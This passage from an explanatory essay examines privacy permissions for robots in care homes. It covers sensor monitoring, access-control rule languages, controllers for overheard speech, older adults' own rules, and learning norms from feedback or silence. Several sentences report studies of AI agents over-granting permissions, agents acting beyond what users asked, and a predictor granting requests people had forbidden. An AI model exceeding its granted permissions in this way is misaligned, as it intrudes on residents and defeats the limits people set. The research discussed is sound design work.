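Visitors and children may not know there is an operator. A company could have the robot announce that a person is taking over and give the operator's name, send the operator only coarse images unless the task needs more, and let anyone in the room end the session. The default should be stricter for the robot with the glass of water. If it gets stuck near the curtain during the wash, it should ask the care worker to move the wheelchair before it shows the room to an operator.

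### Monitoring that residents accepted

Some people have lived contentedly with sensors for years. Ambient assisted living means building sensors and software into a home to support or monitor an older or disabled person. The best-known example is probably TigerPlace, a housing complex for older people in Missouri. Researchers fitted apartments there with devices such as motion and bed sensors, which alerted nurses when a resident's habits changed in a way that might mean illness. Marilyn Rantz and colleagues reported in 2015 that residents with sensors stayed an average of 1,557 days, compared with 936 days for residents without them. Residents were not assigned to the two groups at random, so some of the gap may exist because those with sensors were healthier or more determined.

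The sensors served the same wish for independence that ARIIA's review found, and the alerts went to nurses who already cared for the residents. In a 2009 study by George Demiris and colleagues, older participants were also more comfortable with cameras that showed people only as silhouettes than with ordinary video.

In Nissenbaum's terms, the nurse was a familiar recipient, the information was limited and it was used for the resident's own purpose. The Australian pilot shared some of these features, since its alerts were in plain text and care staff acted on them. That may be why so many of its residents were not bothered by a system that hardly worked. Oxevision also sends its alerts to care staff, but many of its patients had not chosen to be in hospital or to have a camera.

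Sensors can cause problems even without a camera. Dementia Australia gives the example of a black sensor mat beside a bed, which may look like a hole in the floor to someone with dementia. A resident who is afraid to step over it may stay in bed. The organisation therefore wants people with dementia to test such products. They should test robots too, since a machine that engineers find friendly might not seem friendly to a person who wakes at night and can't remember what it is.

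### Which failures could a more perceptive robot have avoided?

The table sorts these cases by the permission that failed and by cause. In a failure of context, the system misread the situation. In a failure of security, an outsider got in. In a failure of purpose, someone used the data for something other than the agreed purpose. In a failure of governance, the people responsible had not set proper rules or had not followed them.

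| What happened | Permission that failed | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Software took a kneeling care worker for a fall and saved a clip | Inference, then recording | Context |
| "Violence" alerts cast suspicion on staff | Inference | Purpose, context |
| Patients had cameras in their bedrooms without agreeing | Observation, recording | Governance |
| Staff muted or missed alerts | None; nobody acted on the inference | Governance, false alarms |
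| Labelling workers posted images from test vacuums | Sharing | Governance |
| A Ring employee watched women's recordings | Sharing | Purpose, governance |
| Intruders took over robot vacuums | Entry, observation | Security |

A robot that understands people better would clearly prevent only the failures of context. Sophie Alderman's case is different, because a camera that worked out her fear of cameras by watching her would already have distressed her. Anyone who knew about her fear could have predicted that distress, but the knowledge had to come from her or her records, and a member of staff had to act on it before switching anything on.

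Better perception could make the other failures worse. A vacuum that can only tell a chair from a wall holds little information for a thief or a nosy employee to find. A robot that recognises each resident and detects when she washes or has been crying holds far more, and its owner will find more uses for that information. The information helps the robot act tactfully, but it also puts the household at greater risk if the company's security or staff are no better than Ring's were.

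The builder therefore needs engineers to teach the robot judgement, such as that a kneeling care worker is probably helping someone. It needs other people to decide who may open the stored images, how long to keep them, who answers an alert at night and what happens when nobody does. A care home should be able to get these decisions in writing before the robot arrives, and should check them again after any software update that gives the robot new abilities.

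The robot with the glass of water might glimpse the care worker through the gap in the curtain, kneeling to dry the roommate's feet. The Australian software might have logged this as a fall, telephoned the staff and kept six and a half minutes of footage of the wash for seven years. A better robot would recognise the posture, or stop and ask from the doorway whether anyone needs help. If it still made a mistake in a home that had forbidden it to store images, it would interrupt the wash unnecessarily but record nothing.

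## Can permissions be written down as rules?

A ban on storing images works even when a robot misreads a scene, because software can enforce it without understanding the scene. Many other permissions could also be written in advance as rules, and software could check each action against them before the robot moves or switches on a camera. It is hard, however, to word rules so that they still produce the right result in situations the writer never imagined.

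### How a set of rules reaches a decision

Access control is the part of computer security that deals with who may do what with a file or device. A rule usually specifies a role (such as the nurse on duty), an action, the thing acted on, and any conditions. For a care robot, the thing acted on might be a room or a type of data, and the conditions might include the time of day or what the people in the room are doing.

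*Rethinking Access Control and Authentication for the Home Internet of Things (IoT)* (2018) argues for setting permissions by action instead of by device. In its online study, 425 people wanted very different rules for different actions. This approach suits a robot well, since a single "robot allowed" switch would cover both bringing water and streaming video.

Designers also have to decide what the system does when no rule applies and when two rules conflict. *Cedar* (2024) describes a language for access rules in which the software denies any request that no rule permits, which engineers call default deny. It also denies a request if one rule permits it and another forbids it. The order of the rules makes no difference, and the same request under the same circumstances always gets the same answer.

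Information can have a strict default too. Rueben and colleagues suggest sorting people into clearance levels, so that a robot tells a family member things it would not tell a guest. Anything new the robot learns would stay at the strictest level until someone lowers it.

### The glass of water under seven rules

Here is a small set of rules for the robot bringing water to a shared bedroom while a care worker washes the roommate:

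```
The robot may do nothing without a PERMIT. A FORBID beats a PERMIT.

PERMIT  listen       after knocking, for a reply or an objection only
PERMIT  enter        a bedroom, if one of its residents asked for the robot
                     and someone inside has invited it in
PERMIT  look         around a bedroom in coarse images, if it may enter
PERMIT  tell         the nurse on duty why an errand is late
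FORBID  enter, look  if anyone in the room is washing or dressing
FORBID  enter, look  if anyone in the room has objected
FORBID  record       in bedrooms and bathrooms
```

The permit to listen is easy to forget. Listening to a bedroom is a way of observing it, so without this permit the robot could knock but not listen for the answer. The table shows the errand step by step.

| What happens | Requested action | Decision |
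|---|---|---|
| The robot finds the door ajar | Look inside | Denied, because nobody has invited it in |
| It knocks, and the care worker calls "Just a minute!" | Enter | Denied, because this is not an invitation |
| She adds, "Or come in, I'm only washing her" | Enter | Denied, because the ban during washing beats the invitation |
| Five minutes pass | Tell the nurse why the water is late | Allowed |
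| The resident's son asks about the delay | Tell him about the wash | Denied, because no permit covers visitors |
| The care worker calls "All done, come in" | Enter and look | Allowed, in coarse images |
| The robot bumps into a wheelchair | Save the images for an engineer | Denied, because nobody may record in a bedroom |

Although no rule currently permits recording, the ban on it protects residents against later changes. If the manufacturer adds a rule permitting maintenance logs next year, the ban will still override it in bedrooms.

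Every refusal in the table comes from a specific rule, which is the main advantage of writing the rules down. The roommate or her family can read them before the robot arrives and argue about any they dislike. If the robot enters during a wash anyway, an investigator can find out whether the rules allowed it or the robot failed to follow them.

### A controller for overheard conversations

Rules about repeating speech are harder to write, because people can say almost anything in front of a robot. *CONFIDANT* (Tang, Sullivan and colleagues, 2022) derived such rules from the opinions of many people. In one of its scenarios, a robot passing a girl's bedroom overhears her planning to sneak out to a party. That evening, her father asks the robot whether it has seen her.

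Their privacy controller first turns the recorded conversation into text and counts the speakers. Language software then estimates the mood on a five-step scale from negative to positive, assigns a topic and looks for phrases similar to "Don't tell anyone this". The controller uses the number of words as a rough measure of detail. The design assumes that the robot already knows the location and how the speakers are related.

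Rules link combinations of these seven features to a low, moderate or high level of control. The robot can share the conversation freely at the low level, can share some of it at the moderate level, and should keep it secret at the high level.

To create the rules, the researchers had 174 Americans each rate five scenes from a pool of 58. They had written 16 around possible privacy violations and taken the rest from film scripts. The average ratings determined each scene's level. An algorithm then searched 46 of the scenes for features that tended to go with each level. One resulting rule assigns high control to a slightly negative conversation between two people with a professional relationship. When several rules match a new conversation, the level with the most weighted support is applied.

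The controller chose the same level as the raters for 80.43% of the scenes used to create the rules and for eight of the 12 scenes held back for testing (66.67%). One more or one fewer match among those 12 would have changed the test result by about eight percentage points.

In a second survey, 95 people watched videos of someone asking the robot about an earlier conversation. They compared the controller's answers with those of a robot that always told everything it knew. On a scale from 0 to 6, the controller scored 3.66 for respecting privacy norms, against 1.70 for the other robot. For social norms the scores were 3.77 and 2.13, and for trust they were 2.87 and 1.51.

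These are large improvements over a robot with no discretion. The study did not test a robot that keeps quiet about everything, or one that obeys only explicit requests for secrecy, and either might have done just as well. Even with the controller, trust stayed below the middle of the scale.

A more basic problem is that the seven features describe the overheard conversation but not the person who later asks about it. In the survey of voice assistants by Abdi and colleagues, the recipient of the information had the most influence on what people accepted. The girl's father and her best friend should not necessarily get the same answer.

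The researchers also left out conversations about abuse, drug use and severe illness to avoid distressing participants. Care home residents and staff talk about illness every day, so a home could not rely on these rules without collecting more ratings. Because the controller has to record and analyse a conversation before classifying it, it protects people only from what the robot repeats, even if they didn't want the robot to listen.

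### What six older adults wanted

The people in those surveys judged a robot's discretion but could not change its rules. In *Rules for Robots*, Xi and Oehlberg (2026) asked six people aged 71 to 82 how they would want to set the rules themselves. The participants met a researcher in their homes for five sessions in late 2024. In the last two, they filled in worksheets about a robot's privacy rules and wrote stories about how the rules might work.

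All six wanted "total", "full" or "complete" control. Bill (all names are pseudonyms) suggested a menu of rules that the owner could accept or turn off. Don wanted a grid showing each kind of information and who could have it.

Their own rules were broad and strict. Valerie wrote, "do not share what I do, where I go, or what I say". Don wanted a robot to start "really locked down" and then open up slowly, as he would with a new acquaintance. Xi and Oehlberg therefore propose default deny, with the owner adding permits as trust grows. This seems right for a companion robot in a private home. In a care home, however, a robot that shared nothing at first would keep information from nurses who need it, so the home would have to agree on a few permits with each resident before the robot starts work.

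Don also wanted an audit trail to show what the robot had actually revealed, to whom and when, because the access list shows only what should happen. Residents would need this record to contest a disclosure, since they may not be in the room when the robot talks to someone. But the trail is itself sensitive. If it includes the full message to the nurse about each late errand, anyone who reads it can work out when the roommate has her washes. It would be safer to log only that the robot explained a delay to the nurse, and to delete old entries.

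These six people were healthy, had no cognitive impairment, and had spent weeks discussing robots and privacy by the time they wrote their rules. Don thought a new owner without this preparation would face "too much of a blank slate". He and others wanted robots to come with standard rules. Karen thought these would at least make buyers aware that they had a decision to make.

### Turning wishes into exact rules

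Karen and Bill noticed that a robot can easily fail to recognise when a rule applies. If the owner forbids it to discuss "inheritance", it may not realise that "I'm leaving John this amount of money" is about inheritance. A category can also be too wide. Don would want the robot to tell someone about his health if he were on the floor with a heart attack, but not to discuss his prescriptions.

AI models can translate plain language into formal rules, but *AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) shows how a translation can look right and still give the wrong people access. In the paper's example, a musician lets her band members download an album. A careless translation gives access to anyone with the role "band member", including members of other bands. A care home could make the same mistake by writing "nurse" in a rule meant only for the resident's own nurse.

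The AutoCedar system breaks the instructions into small statements, and a person or another AI model approves each one. If the instructions don't make clear whether a list of permitted cases is complete, the system asks. It uses the approved statements to work out which requests the rules must allow and which they must deny. A model then writes the rules, and a checking program tests them against these limits for every possible request instead of a sample.

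In 200 cases where the correct rules were known, AutoCedar wrote equivalent rules 89% of the time, compared with 66% when the same model wrote the rules directly. The gap was wider on 316 requests based on documents from healthcare, education and conference management, where AutoCedar's rules decided 268 requests correctly and the directly written rules decided 109.

The checking program can prove that the rules match the approved statements, but it can't check whether the reviewer approved the right ones. Some wishes are also hard to word exactly. Valerie wanted the robot to "be vague" so that visitors would not feel insulted, and no list of conditions defines how vague it should be. *A Contextual Architecture for Privacy Aware Robot Behavior* proposes letting users write policies in ordinary language that the robot interprets as it goes. That would suit Valerie's request, but she could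 no longer be sure in advance what the robot would say. Strict rules should probably still determine whether the robot may speak about something, with only the phrasing left to its judgement.

### Exceptions that nobody wrote down

In Karen's story, a woman called June has forbidden her robot to reveal her activities or medications to anyone. When June collapses, the robot withholds information that the emergency responders need. She survives and loosens the rule, but a real owner might not live to do so.

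The seven rules for the glass of water have a similar gap. Suppose the care worker slips during the wash and cries for help. The robot can't enter, and it isn't permitted to call anyone, since it may tell the nurse only about late errands. It isn't supposed to listen for cries either. The home could fix this by permitting the robot to listen for calls for help and alert staff, while still banning it from entering during a wash.

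Sometimes the exception needs an exception of its own. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) discusses a rule for a healthcare robot that opens the curtains when the user asks, unless the user is undressed. If the user is undressed but highly distressed, the robot opens them after all. Written as two questions in order, the rule is clear:

```
1. Is the user dressed?            Yes: open.   No: go to question 2.
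2. Is the user highly distressed?  Yes: open.   No: leave closed.
```

In a system where bans always override permits, adding a permit for distressed users would have no effect. Whoever writes the rules would have to narrow the ban to users who are undressed and not highly distressed. Even then, the rule would leave out finding the person a dressing gown, which is what a good carer would probably do.

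Software can find some of these problems before a robot goes into use. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) describes rules for a prototype care robot. If the robot finds someone on the floor, it must call emergency support within four minutes, but it must hold off if the person does not agree to the call. If the smoke alarm sounds, it must call within two minutes. A checking program found that these rules conflict when someone who has fallen refuses help and the alarm then goes off.

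Another check found that the robot would never call for help if a person was unconscious, because an unconscious person can't agree to anything. The researchers repaired the rule by limiting the ban to one minute and to people who respond when the robot speaks to them. The robot must now be able to ask "Are you okay?" and recognise whether the person responds.

Some rules conflict even when they are drafted correctly. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes one rule that notifies a caregiver when a user is at high risk and another that blocks the notification when the user has asked for privacy. A program can flag the conflict, but people have to decide how much risk the user may choose to take.

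Checking programs can also look for harmful behaviour that the rules fail to prevent. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025), which describes one such tool, calls a set of rules insufficient if a robot could obey all of them and still do something undesirable. But someone has to list the undesirable behaviour first. John, another of the six older adults, doubted that anyone could verify a robot's privacy rules in advance, and worried that a flaw might go unnoticed for years until "some quirky situation" exposed it. The tools reduce that risk but don't eliminate it, so a care home should also rehearse its rules with staff and residents, who will think of situations that engineers don't.

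### The trouble with "off while bathing"

A complete and exact rule can still depend on information the robot doesn't have. A robot that uses its camera to check whether someone is bathing has already broken the Illinois condition on filming baths. The check may also give the wrong answer, since AI models still make mistakes about what people are doing.

The way software handles missing facts can make this worse. According to *How We Built Cedar* (2024), if evaluating a rule causes an error, the software ignores that rule and decides using the others. This is harmless when the rule is a permit, because the robot only loses a permission. But suppose the ban during washing depends on a signal from a bathroom sensor, and the signal is missing, which causes an error. The software then ignores the ban, and an invitation from the resident is enough to let the robot in.

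The home can avoid this by permitting entry only when someone inside has confirmed that nobody is washing or dressing, rather than forbidding entry when someone is washing. A broken sensor, a misheard word or silence would then keep the robot out. The robot would sometimes wait outside a room where everyone is dressed, but this matters little if the errand can wait. The home would still need a separate rule for emergencies.

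Another option is to get the fact from something other than the robot. *Situational Access Control in the Internet of Things* (Schuster, Shmatikov and Tromer, 2018) proposes separate components that work out the situation and report it to the access-control software, so that software doesn't need access to the sensors. A care home could put a switch on the curtain rail that tells the robot only whether the curtain is closed. A closed curtain doesn't always mean someone is being washed, but the robot could assume it does.

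### Limits built into the robot

Some limits don't require the robot to recognise anything. A lens cover stops the camera from recording a bath even if the software hasn't detected one. Engineers can also choose sensors that never collect the detail, such as the very low-resolution cameras that Huang and colleagues studied, or a bumper that detects furniture by touch.

Rueben and colleagues recommend blurring images in the camera's built-in software, so that the robot's operating system can't access the sharp version. They also suggest mounting the camera too low to see documents on tables and desks. However, the robot might then be unable to do tasks that require a higher view, and in a care home it could see under the bed curtains.

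A no-go zone that exists only in software is less reliable than a closed door, because it depends on the robot knowing where it is and on nobody tampering with the map. 1X promises that owners of its NEO robot will be able to mark rooms such as bedrooms and bathrooms as off limits, according to Ynetnews' *NEO*, but the promise covers the times when a remote operator is in control. The Jerusalem Post reports that the company's chief executive acknowledged a constant risk of security breaches.

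A robot that sends out less data may still reveal which home it is in. Xu and Ayday (2026), in *Seeing Less Is Not Seeing Safely*, compared three kinds of map that a robot could send to outside navigation software instead of pictures. In simulated homes, the robot navigated equally well with all three. But an attacking program, given a slightly altered map and a gallery of homes, picked the right home 53% of the time with one kind of map and 97% with another. Two of the three kinds had reduced detail, and the more abstract of these was easier to match in one set of simulated homes and harder in another, so a builder can't assume that removing detail makes a map safer.

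Other changes worked much better. When the robot sent its destination as a region of the room instead of naming the object there, the attacking program's score for identifying the object fell from a perfect 1.0 to 0.077, and the robot still succeeded in 99.5% of trials. The robot with the water could likewise send outside software a patch of floor to reach, without mentioning that the patch is beside a particular resident's bed.

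Physical limits also block helpful actions. A robot with its lens covered can't see a resident lying on the floor, and one that can't enter the bathroom can't bring a towel. These limits suit cases where almost no errand would justify an exception, such as storing pictures of someone washing.

### Who keeps the rules up to date?

A care home's rules go out of date whenever a nurse changes shifts, a new roommate moves in or a resident withdraws a permission. Five kinds of permission, six rooms and ten people make 300 combinations, even without accounting for the time of day. John called writing so many rules "awfully laborious", and busy staff would probably agree.

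With broad defaults, the home has to write down only the exceptions. A rule that names a role, such as "the nurse on duty", doesn't need rewriting at every shift as long as the rota is right. AutoCedar keeps a log that links each approved statement to the sentence it came from, so when an instruction changes, the reviewer has to recheck only the parts that depend on it.

Some changes are harder to notice. In a story by John, a man called Pat enjoys identifying trees on walks with his robot. The robot praises Pat's knowledge to an old friend, then adds that Pat has recently begun to forget some of the species. Talking about trees was harmless until it revealed Pat's memory loss. John suggested that the robot's permission to talk about its owner should expire, with regular checks for changes in the owner's mental abilities. Those checks would collect sensitive information about Pat, so it might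 be kinder to set a fixed date for reviewing the rules with him.

Someone else may eventually have to maintain the rules. Karen and Bill would give the job to a person with power of attorney. The participant known as Historic wanted a second person to witness important changes, in case the two saw things differently. That would also make it harder for one relative to quietly give themselves access to everything.

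The robot could help keep the rules up to date by learning new ones from what it observes. Don liked the idea because "I can't think of everything", and Historic was also open to it. Valerie wanted to be present whenever the robot learned this way. Bill worried that a robot might overhear Karen telling a friend something and conclude that it could tell anyone. Even Don and Historic wanted to approve a new rule before the robot used it. For example, after a month of errands, the robot might suggest skipping the knock at half past ten because the wash has always finished by then. The roommate should be able to refuse.

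## Can a robot learn a household's privacy norms?

After a month of errands, a robot might offer to skip the knock at half past ten because the wash has always been over by then. Learning such patterns could save a care home from writing many rules, but the patterns only describe what has happened so far. The errands may have revealed nothing about whether the roommate wants a robot to come in unannounced after the wash.

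A robot can draw on five sources of evidence about what she would accept.

| Source | What the robot learns | What updates it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population surveys | What most people accept | Another survey | This household, and people who don't fill in surveys |
| A language model's general knowledge | Customs that people have written about | A new model, or instructions from the home | Private arrangements that nobody wrote down |
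| Demonstrations | What people in the home usually do | Each new observation | Why they do it, and whether they should |
| Corrections | Which of its acts were wrong | Each complaint or instruction | Harm that nobody noticed or dared to mention |
| One person's past choices | What she tends to allow | Each new choice | Changes of mind, and answers she gave without thinking |

### Starting from surveys and general knowledge

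A new robot has no experience with the people in the home, so it has to start from what people in general accept, which is a rough guess at what this household accepts. Even the rule that a partner may receive information failed in more than a quarter of the cases that Abdi and colleagues collected.

Personal details are only modestly useful for predicting which permissions someone will grant. *Structure-Aware Transformers for Hierarchical Authorization in Personal AI Agents* (Cui, Ding and Bi, 2026) trains a model called PATH to predict the permissions a person will give an AI agent, using background information such as demographics, trust in AI and how much the person values privacy. On 51 real people who were not in its training data, PATH had an AUC of 0.68. This means that, given one permission that people granted and one that they did not grant, the model rates the granted one as more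 likely about 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. So even if a care robot knows that a resident is 85 and distrusts technology, it probably can't predict well whether she minds having it at her bedside.

PATH does build in one sensible constraint. Some permissions presuppose others, so the model multiplies the probability of a permission by the probabilities of those it depends on. A robot can't keep a picture without taking one. Suppose there is a 60% chance that a resident lets the robot look at her, and a 10% chance that, if so, she also lets it keep the picture:

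P(keep) = P(look) × P(keep, given look) = 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06

If she refused to let the robot look, that would rule out recording, but if she agreed, the chance of recording would still be only one in ten.

A language model is trained on enormous amounts of text, so it can draw on broader knowledge than surveys provide. From the first day, it can connect a drawn curtain and the sound of water with washing, even if no survey covered either. But its training can't cover a particular resident's preference for keeping her door open while she naps.

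A robot may also know a norm but apply it inconsistently. *"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (2026) describes tests that presented artificial permission requests to AI agents operating a phone. The agents' decisions depended on who seemed to be asking and on the current task, and they did not consistently grant only what was needed. The tests covered just five apps, but a robot delivering a glass of water must make a similar decision about whether to enter when it finds a door ajar.

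*Privacy Agents* (Grabler, Hirschmanner and colleagues, 2024) proposes using a second language-model program to protect privacy. In workshops at two Austrian care homes, care workers repeatedly asked for help with their paperwork. The researchers built a prototype that records the conversation during care, transcribes it and summarises the care tasks for the worker to check. The proposed privacy agent would process the transcript before it is summarised. It would identify Nissenbaum's five parameters, compare them with the norms of care, and mask or drop whatever doesn't fit. For example, it would allow a resident's blood sugar into the summary but keep out a care worker's remark about her own family.

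Only a small part of this has been demonstrated so far. Care workers acted out a scene with a training mannequin, and a model that detects personal identifiers found the names "Anna" and "Gabi" in the transcript. In the same scene, the resident complains of back pain. Her pain is more sensitive than her daughter's first name, but the nurse needs to know about it, so detecting private words is not enough to judge who should receive them. The agent also doesn't learn its norms, because staff would switch on a ready-made set by hand, much like a phone's do-not-disturb mode. It decides what to keep only after the microphone has picked up everything.

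### Teaching a robot by example and correction

Psychologists and roboticists were working on norm learning before language models became good at conversation. Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle, in *Learning Behavioral Norms in Uncertain and Changing Contexts*, proposed a way of writing norms that keeps both the context and the uncertainty:

in context C, action A is permissible, with certainty [α, β]

The same form works for forbidden or obligatory actions. The two numbers come from Dempster-Shafer theory, a way of reasoning with incomplete evidence. The lower number measures how far the evidence supports the norm, and the upper number measures how far the evidence is compatible with it.

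Ayub and Wagner (2020), in *What am I allowed to do here?*, tested whether Pepper, a humanoid robot, could learn the norms of different rooms. They drove it to ten places on a university campus, two each of bathrooms, classrooms, libraries, offices and kitchens. At each stop, Pepper filmed its surroundings, guessed what kind of room it was in and asked the experimenter up to three yes-or-no questions about what it was allowed to do. It represented each permission as an interval, which a first "no" set to [0, 0] and a first "yes" to [1, 1]. When the experimenter banned quiet talk in one library and allowed it in the next, the interval became [0, 0.5] to reflect the conflicting answers.

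Pepper treated the type of room as the context, so it would apply the same norms in a bedroom during a wash as during a chat between friends. It also identified only eight of the ten places correctly. The experimenter had allowed watching in kitchens and forbidden it in bathrooms, so confusing the two would have been a serious mistake.

A single experimenter also can't determine what a community accepts. The method Malle, Rosen and colleagues describe in *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots* starts with a study of the community's norms and ends with its members repeatedly judging the robot's behaviour. In a care home, those members should include residents, since they and the staff may want different things from a robot at the door.

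In *Calibrated Human-Robot Teaching*, participants taught a simulated robot to behave properly in a healthcare setting by telling it what to do or rating what it proposed. Of the participants, 89.5% used both methods, switching between them as they saw how well the robot was learning. *Norm Learning with Reward Models from Instructive and Evaluative Feedback* presents an algorithm that learns from both at once. Learning from both matters at a bedroom door, where "Bad robot!" could refer to the entry, the noise or the time of day, while "Wait until I answer" specifies what to do next time.

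Learning from demonstrations takes less of people's time. *EgoAsk* (2026) describes methods that infer who owns an object from who carries it, which could help a robot work out whose letters are on the table. But a demonstration doesn't show why someone did something. If a care worker steps behind a curtain to wash someone, a robot that copied her would follow her in, even though it doesn't have her reason for entering.

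### Privacy as something the robot keeps learning

In *Human-Robot Interaction in Embodied Intelligence Demands a Shift From Static Privacy Controls*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) combine several of these methods. They argue that fixed settings are inadequate for a machine that reasons, and that it should keep learning each user's norms, using Nissenbaum's parameters to describe each situation. They worry most about what a robot can infer. A robot that notices a special diet, a glucose monitor and an insulin pen can conclude that someone has diabetes, even if nobody told it.

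In their formulation, the robot tries to maximise a total over time, with later steps counting for less:

value of a step = task reward − λ × privacy cost

The privacy harm depends on the situation, what the robot infers and what it does. The weight λ (lambda) is how much this person cares about privacy compared with getting the task done. Suppose bringing the water at once is worth 10, entering during a wash has a privacy harm of 4, and waiting scores 0 for any λ. With λ = 2, entering scores 10 − 2 × 4 = 2, so the robot goes in. With λ = 3, entering scores 10 − 3 × 4 = −2, so the robot waits.

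The robot would learn λ and the costs from the people around it. They might give it an order ("Never look at the documents on my desk"), correct it ("That's private"), or hint by turning it away, covering something or lowering their voice. Zhang and colleagues expect hints to be the most frequent signal and the noisiest. Hints may be less frequent than they expect, since most of the people with a robot in the room in the surprise-party experiment by Caine and colleagues hid nothing from it.

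In this sum, a large enough reward can outweigh any intrusion, and better learning wouldn't fix that. If the water were worth 20, the robot would walk in on the wash even with λ = 3. Zhang and colleagues propose turning direct orders into prohibited areas, and a care home could likewise prohibit entry during washing before the robot learns anything. It is unclear whose λ should count in a shared room. The paper lists conflicts between users as an open problem, along with guests, ambiguous feedback and how to make a robot forget. It is a position paper and reports no experiment.

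### Predicting someone's next answer

Learning from a person's own choices has been tried longest on phones, where apps ask for access to things like location and people tire of answering. In 2015 Primal Wijesekera and colleagues published a field study of Android permissions and contextual integrity, and in 2016 Bin Liu and colleagues presented an assistant that recommended permission settings to each user. Phone permission systems only had to handle a short, known list of resources. Wu, Yang and colleagues point out in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) that an AI agent keeps encountering new kinds of data. A robot that moves around a home does too.

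Researchers asked 205 Americans whether a future assistant could share particular data with particular tools. Participants could answer "always" or "never", or say yes or no for now and be asked again later. A language model then predicted each person's decisions from their earlier ones and from high-confidence suggestions by a second program, which looked for people with similar answers. The system predicted 85.1% of decisions correctly, but it also granted 15.2% of the requests that people had said they would never allow.

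The 85.1% is less impressive than it looks. The test counted only "always" and "never" answers, which made up less than half of the total, and left out every case in which someone wanted to be asked again. Of the answers counted, 69% were "always". A program that granted every request would have scored 69%, slightly more than the predictor's 66.9% before it had seen any of a person's choices, but it would also have granted everything that people refused. The home was the hardest area to predict, at 80.1%, and the questions there concerned a lighting controller. Nobody has shown that a person's choices about lighting predict what privacy they want while being washed.

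Past choices can also mislead a predictor about what people want, even when it correctly predicts what they will choose. When participants mistakenly thought a tool needed some data, they agreed to share it about 78% of the time. A predictor trained on those answers would treat the misunderstanding as a preference.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people supervise a simulated assistant through 18 scripted actions, and some of them set standing rules first. In nearly half of cases (66 of 140), their answers to two sample requests in the same category, such as spending money, did not match. They later approved 24 of 56 unrequested actions of a kind they had earlier said the assistant should never take. Yan's data don't show whether they had changed their minds or stopped paying attention, and a robot that learns from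 approvals couldn't tell either.

*Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) describes a programming assistant that decides when to check with its user. Hedwig first tests each action against fixed rules, which limit the damage its mistakes can do. A small statistical model then scores the action on 13 features, including how far its effects could spread and how often the user has refused something similar. The model adjusts after every decision. In a test with invented users, a cautious user needed four check-ins, and Hedwig made all four plus two unnecessary ones. A rival assistant, given the same preferences as written instructions, made two of the four. With an easy-going user, Hedwig made four unnecessary check-ins.

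A care robot could learn in the same way, provided its features include who is in the room. Otherwise, five welcome deliveries to a dressed resident would make it more likely to enter while a resident is being washed. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) adds that a learned preference can fade with time, unlike permission granted through an "always allow" button. Fading would suit a home where residents' health and roommates change.

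### What silence is worth

Residents rarely answer formal questions about a robot. They usually say nothing, so a robot that learns from feedback has to interpret their silence.

Suppose the robot enters without announcing itself. Before the first entry it puts the chance that the resident welcomes this at 0.2. If she does welcome it, she never protests. If she doesn't, she protests at each entry with probability p. After n silent entries, Bayes' rule gives

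P(welcome) = 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × (1 − p)ⁿ)

| Chance that an unwilling resident protests each time | After 1 silent entry | After 5 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.33 | 0.89 | over 0.99 |
| 10% | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.67 |
| 0% | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

If an outspoken woman says nothing on five occasions when a robot enters, that is fairly good evidence that she doesn't mind. But if someone who would protest only one in ten unwelcome entries is silent all five times, the probability that she doesn't mind is only 0.30. The robot would need 33 entries without a protest from her to be as confident as it is about the outspoken woman after five.

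Frail and dependent people are often in the lower rows. A resident may be asleep, have trouble speaking, or not know that the robot would leave if she told it to. She may also worry about annoying the staff who wash and feed her. A robot that assumes everyone protests half the time when they object would therefore be most overconfident that it has permission from the people least able to stop it.

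Repetition doesn't fix this, because whatever kept her quiet on Monday probably keeps her quiet on Tuesday too. Suppose an unwilling resident is equally likely to be someone who would protest half the time or someone who could never protest at all. Then the robot's estimate that she is willing can't rise above one-third, even after a thousand silent entries.

The robot also cannot work out p from silence alone, since a contented resident and an intimidated one can look the same to it. Somebody she trusts has to ask her, or tell the robot how she shows displeasure. Once the robot can recognise a sign such as turning to the wall, the absence of that sign is some evidence that she doesn't object. If a resident has no reliable way to object, the robot should not treat silence as evidence of consent, and should keep knocking.

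### Learning by watching people who haven't agreed

When the robot made the first of those silent entries, it estimated an 80% chance that the resident didn't want it there, so it was learning about a boundary by crossing it. Pepper similarly filmed two bathrooms before learning that it must not use its camera in bathrooms.

More learning also means more data, as *Beyond Tasks* (2026) warns. Even a robot's considerate behaviour can reveal private information. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026) notes that an onlooker can infer someone's routines or health from how a robot treats them. For example, if the robot never approaches one bed between ten and half past ten, a regular visitor may guess why.

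Much of this is avoidable, because a robot doesn't have to watch people to learn from them. Staff can describe a resident's routine, with her agreement. While developing a system, engineers can record acted scenes instead of real care, as Grabler and colleagues did. Corrections need little extra sensing, since someone who shouts "Out!" is already addressing the robot. Pepper deleted its pictures after extracting what it needed, although a summary of someone's habits can be as revealing as a photograph. *Fine-Tuning Robot Policies While Maintaining User Privacy* (2025) describes a robot that applies a person's preferences only when it receives her key, so other users can't discover them.

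These methods don't justify having a robot sit in a bedroom to learn its customs. That observation has a separate purpose, which a request for a glass of water doesn't cover, so the home should ask for permission separately and set an end date. If the residents refuse, the robot can still carry water, but it will continue to knock at times when it might not have needed to.

### Bad habits, minorities and strangers

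If staff walk in without knocking, a robot that learns from them will too. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024) describes simulated agents that learn existing norms and comply with them, and contrasts them with people, who also decide when it makes sense to follow a norm. Written rules can also contain mistakes, but a bad habit inside a trained model is much harder to find. It is safer to let the robot add restrictions from observation alone but require a person's approval before it removes any. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) sets a similar limit for software agents, which may learn to ask less often but may never silently allow something the current policy doesn't cover.

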